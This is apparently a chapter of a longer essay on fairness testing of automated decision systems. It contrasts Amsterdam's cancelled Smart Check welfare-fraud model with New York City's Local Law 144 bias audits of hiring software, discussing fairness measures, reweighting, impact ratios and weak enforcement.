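British police could decide for themselves what to do about a bad result from the laboratory they had commissioned. Two city governments made fairness testing part of the process from the start. Amsterdam tested a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and cancelled it when it failed. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to test their hiring software for bias but lets them keep using it whatever the result.

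### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The main account of the Dutch case is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. It draws on the city's internal documents and on the model, which officials gave the reporters on request.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and, if it looks suspicious, passes it to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. Officials hoped it would send fewer people to investigators and be right more often about those it sent, saving €2.4 million a year and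 keeping up to 125 people out of debt collection.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 would go to an investigator.

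The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses results from the first version of the model to show how much depended on that choice.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
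| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Mistaken flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but against Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Fairness measures conflicted in the same way in the COMPAS dispute. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

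A model can do equally well on that measure for both groups and still be more likely to flag innocent applicants in one of them. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of all applicants in each group, which would have satisfied the city, a Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch one 37%.

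In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Officials also ran the same test on their caseworkers, which governments rarely do before replacing staff with software. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

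### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom made serious errors, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom did. If each non-Western application with a serious error counts as 0.83 of a case and each one without counts as 1.25, both totals come to 50. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants also gives totals of 50 and 50, so the model learns as if the two groups made serious errors equally often.

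In the city's tests, reweighting almost eliminated the difference in how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. It also widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the reweighting did not target. Still, internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, described the decision to go on: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." His remark is direct evidence for the acceptance claim, at least among officials, since a good fairness result was their reason to proceed.

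From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It increased the number of people sent to investigators and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the threshold, but the new bias had no such easy fix. Nobody has explained the reversal. Some of it may be chance, because with 1,600 applications the number of mistaken flags in each group must have been fairly small.

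A laboratory test on old data could not have revealed this. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If so, a city has to use its model on real people to find out whether it is fair.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some staff had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. He later told the municipal council that he would have found an algorithm with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The city estimates that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

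### What the welfare recipients had asked

Some of the people Smart Check would examine had told the city to stop long before. In autumn 2021, city staff first presented the plan to Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. One member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The city dropped age and several other variables in response to their comments. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It added that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

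Some arithmetic supports them. The caseworkers flagged about 7% of people. If 3% commit fraud, then at least four of every seven people flagged can't have done so, however the city picks them. A fairness measure affects who those four are. (The city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt if nobody catches them early, so not all of the four would be wasted investigations.)

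Officials carried on for another 20 months. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte had all approved the project. Elected councillors heard of it only in March 2023, and councillor Elisabeth IJmker said that they were "being informed" rather than asked. She worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as what the city thinks of profiling, which "you cannot put into a checkbox". The case supports the narrowing claim better than most of the evidence from courts or police forces, because officials had the larger question in writing and responded with fewer variables and a reweighted model.

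But without fairness testing, Amsterdam would more likely have used a worse model for longer than have listened to the recipients and dropped the idea in 2022. The city had earlier used a cruder scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often, and it suspended that model only after the reporters investigated it.

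Testing therefore made it possible to refuse the system, but on the testers' grounds rather than the recipients'. If the pilot had been accurate and unbiased, the objection of March 2022 would have been just as strong, but the city would probably have expanded the system. The Max Planck Society, whose study of benefit recipients uses Smart Check as its example, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in such systems only slightly. This is to be expected if they object to the screening itself as well as to its mistakes.

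Caseworkers have gone back to screening every application. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds the return to caseworker screening "a bit like no decision", since the old process is also biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the caseworkers discriminate and says her group had always argued this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, excessive paperwork and its distrust of claimants.

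Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Green recommends much the same change, using scores to help people rather than punish them. IJmker also recalls a colleague asking whether the half-million euros could have paid for staff to meet people in person. Losing that opportunity is a real cost, but a small one, and there is no sign that Amsterdam would have spent the money that way.

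### New York's impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor calculates the share of each sex and race that the tool selects, or the share that scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share for the most successful group.

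If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. This only just meets the four-fifths rule, the federal rule of thumb for possible discrimination. But some applicants don't state their sex. The table adds 20 of them to the example, on the assumption that all were women.

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's sex is missing | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
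| 20 more women, all rejected | 50 of 100 | 40 of 120 | 0.67 |
| 20 more women, all advanced | 50 of 100 | 60 of 120 | 1.00 |

Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. The published ratio can therefore be far from the true one.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't cover age or disability. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. Most importantly, the audit doesn't have to examine whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, even though it would be useless to the employer and insulting to the applicants. In at least one published audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number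 generator.

Under federal disparate-impact law, an employer may have to justify a test that shuts out a group, which raises the question of whether the test works. The city's lawmakers required the ratio but left that question out, so the narrowing claim is true of the law's text. Earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues summarise found that industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool and limit the audits to race and sex. That is evidence for the interest claim, though a company can have honest reasons for wanting a narrow rule.

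### Who publishes an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as if they were looking for work, and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers might not have broken the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same program when only one needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives a score, so they can't tell whether it is breaking the law or exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

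Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these audits were below 0.8, but people in the auditing business told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed two ratios below 0.8, without explanation. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because the city's fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation, while a low ratio could help the other side in an expensive discrimination suit. However, in the later and larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers therefore do publish some low ratios, but the city's law imposes no consequences for them.

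The law has led some employers to stop using these tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York, though it still did elsewhere, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others doing the same. These employers seem to have stopped to avoid the law's requirements, not because a tool had tested badly. Such requirements lead employers to drop good tools along with bad ones, and applicants are then judged by human recruiters, whose bias nobody has to measure.

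Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, from a vendor with an interest in alarming employers, reports from the comptroller's audit that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The city relied on complaints and had received two in two years. The low number isn't surprising, because applicants can hardly complain about software if the employer hasn't disclosed using it.

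The city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits. The agency responsible has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the agency has more money and staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

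This should produce more audits, but it wouldn't by itself increase the consequences of a low ratio. Local Law 144 leaves those consequences to applicants, who can decline to apply, and to federal discrimination law. The federal rollback has made that law less of a threat, but workers can still sue, so employers still have a reason to hide bad results.

### Audits as advertising

Vendors and auditors have made broad claims from these audits. Gerchick and colleagues describe one vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, which used only test data, had a dashboard in green, yellow and red, and every result was green. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when the demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers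 found no published audit by this firm in which a tool had failed. (Some of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software.)

Journalists also helped make audited software look acceptable. When the law took effect, one outlet said it made companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", which it doesn't do. The press has since become much more critical. These examples show that companies use audits to make their products look acceptable, as Pymetrics did with its academic audit, but not that anyone believes the advertising. In experiments, job seekers have stayed rather sceptical.

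### What separates the two cities

Groot Wassink could cancel Smart Check, and he also stood to suffer if it discriminated. A similar scandal had brought down the country's government, and he had opponents on the council. His officials had let reporters watch the project and had run the reporters' tests on confidential data, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. An employer in New York can drop a tool just as easily, but it has less to fear from a biased tool that nobody knows about than from a published audit. The vendor could repair the tool for all its customers, but it has no duties under the law.

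Amsterdam had also decided in advance that some results would end the project, and the team knew that failing to correct the bias was one of them. The pilot tested both whether the model was fair and whether it outperformed caseworkers. It is hard to say which failure mattered more. Groot Wassink spoke of bias, but the model also flagged more people without finding more errors among them, which made it hard to defend. An accurate model with the same bias might have got the extra 12 months.

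Who pays the auditor seems to matter less than critics of the industry suppose. Amsterdam paid Deloitte, which approved the project, but the city's own staff produced the results that ended it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had no product to sell, and police still ignored its findings on database searches for over a year. In New York, payment causes harm because the employer that pays the auditor can also withhold the result. If auditors had to send every result to the city, an employer could still choose a lenient auditor but couldn't hide an unfavorable report.

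Neither city gave the affected people the power to refuse the system. The Participation Council could get variables removed, and an applicant in New York can only look for a job elsewhere. A veto would have ended Smart Check in March 2022 and saved some of the money, but it would have left the biased caseworkers in place, and the city might never have learned about their bias.

Two cases aren't enough to show which of these differences is decisive, especially when one is a single public project and the other a market of private employers. The lack of a minimum ratio is the easiest difference to change, and Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set one. That would let New York stop a tool for being biased. It would also give vendors something more valuable to advertise, as Virginia's accuracy requirement for facial recognition did. But a tool that picked applicants at random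 would meet the minimum too, unless the city also tested whether the tools pick good workers.
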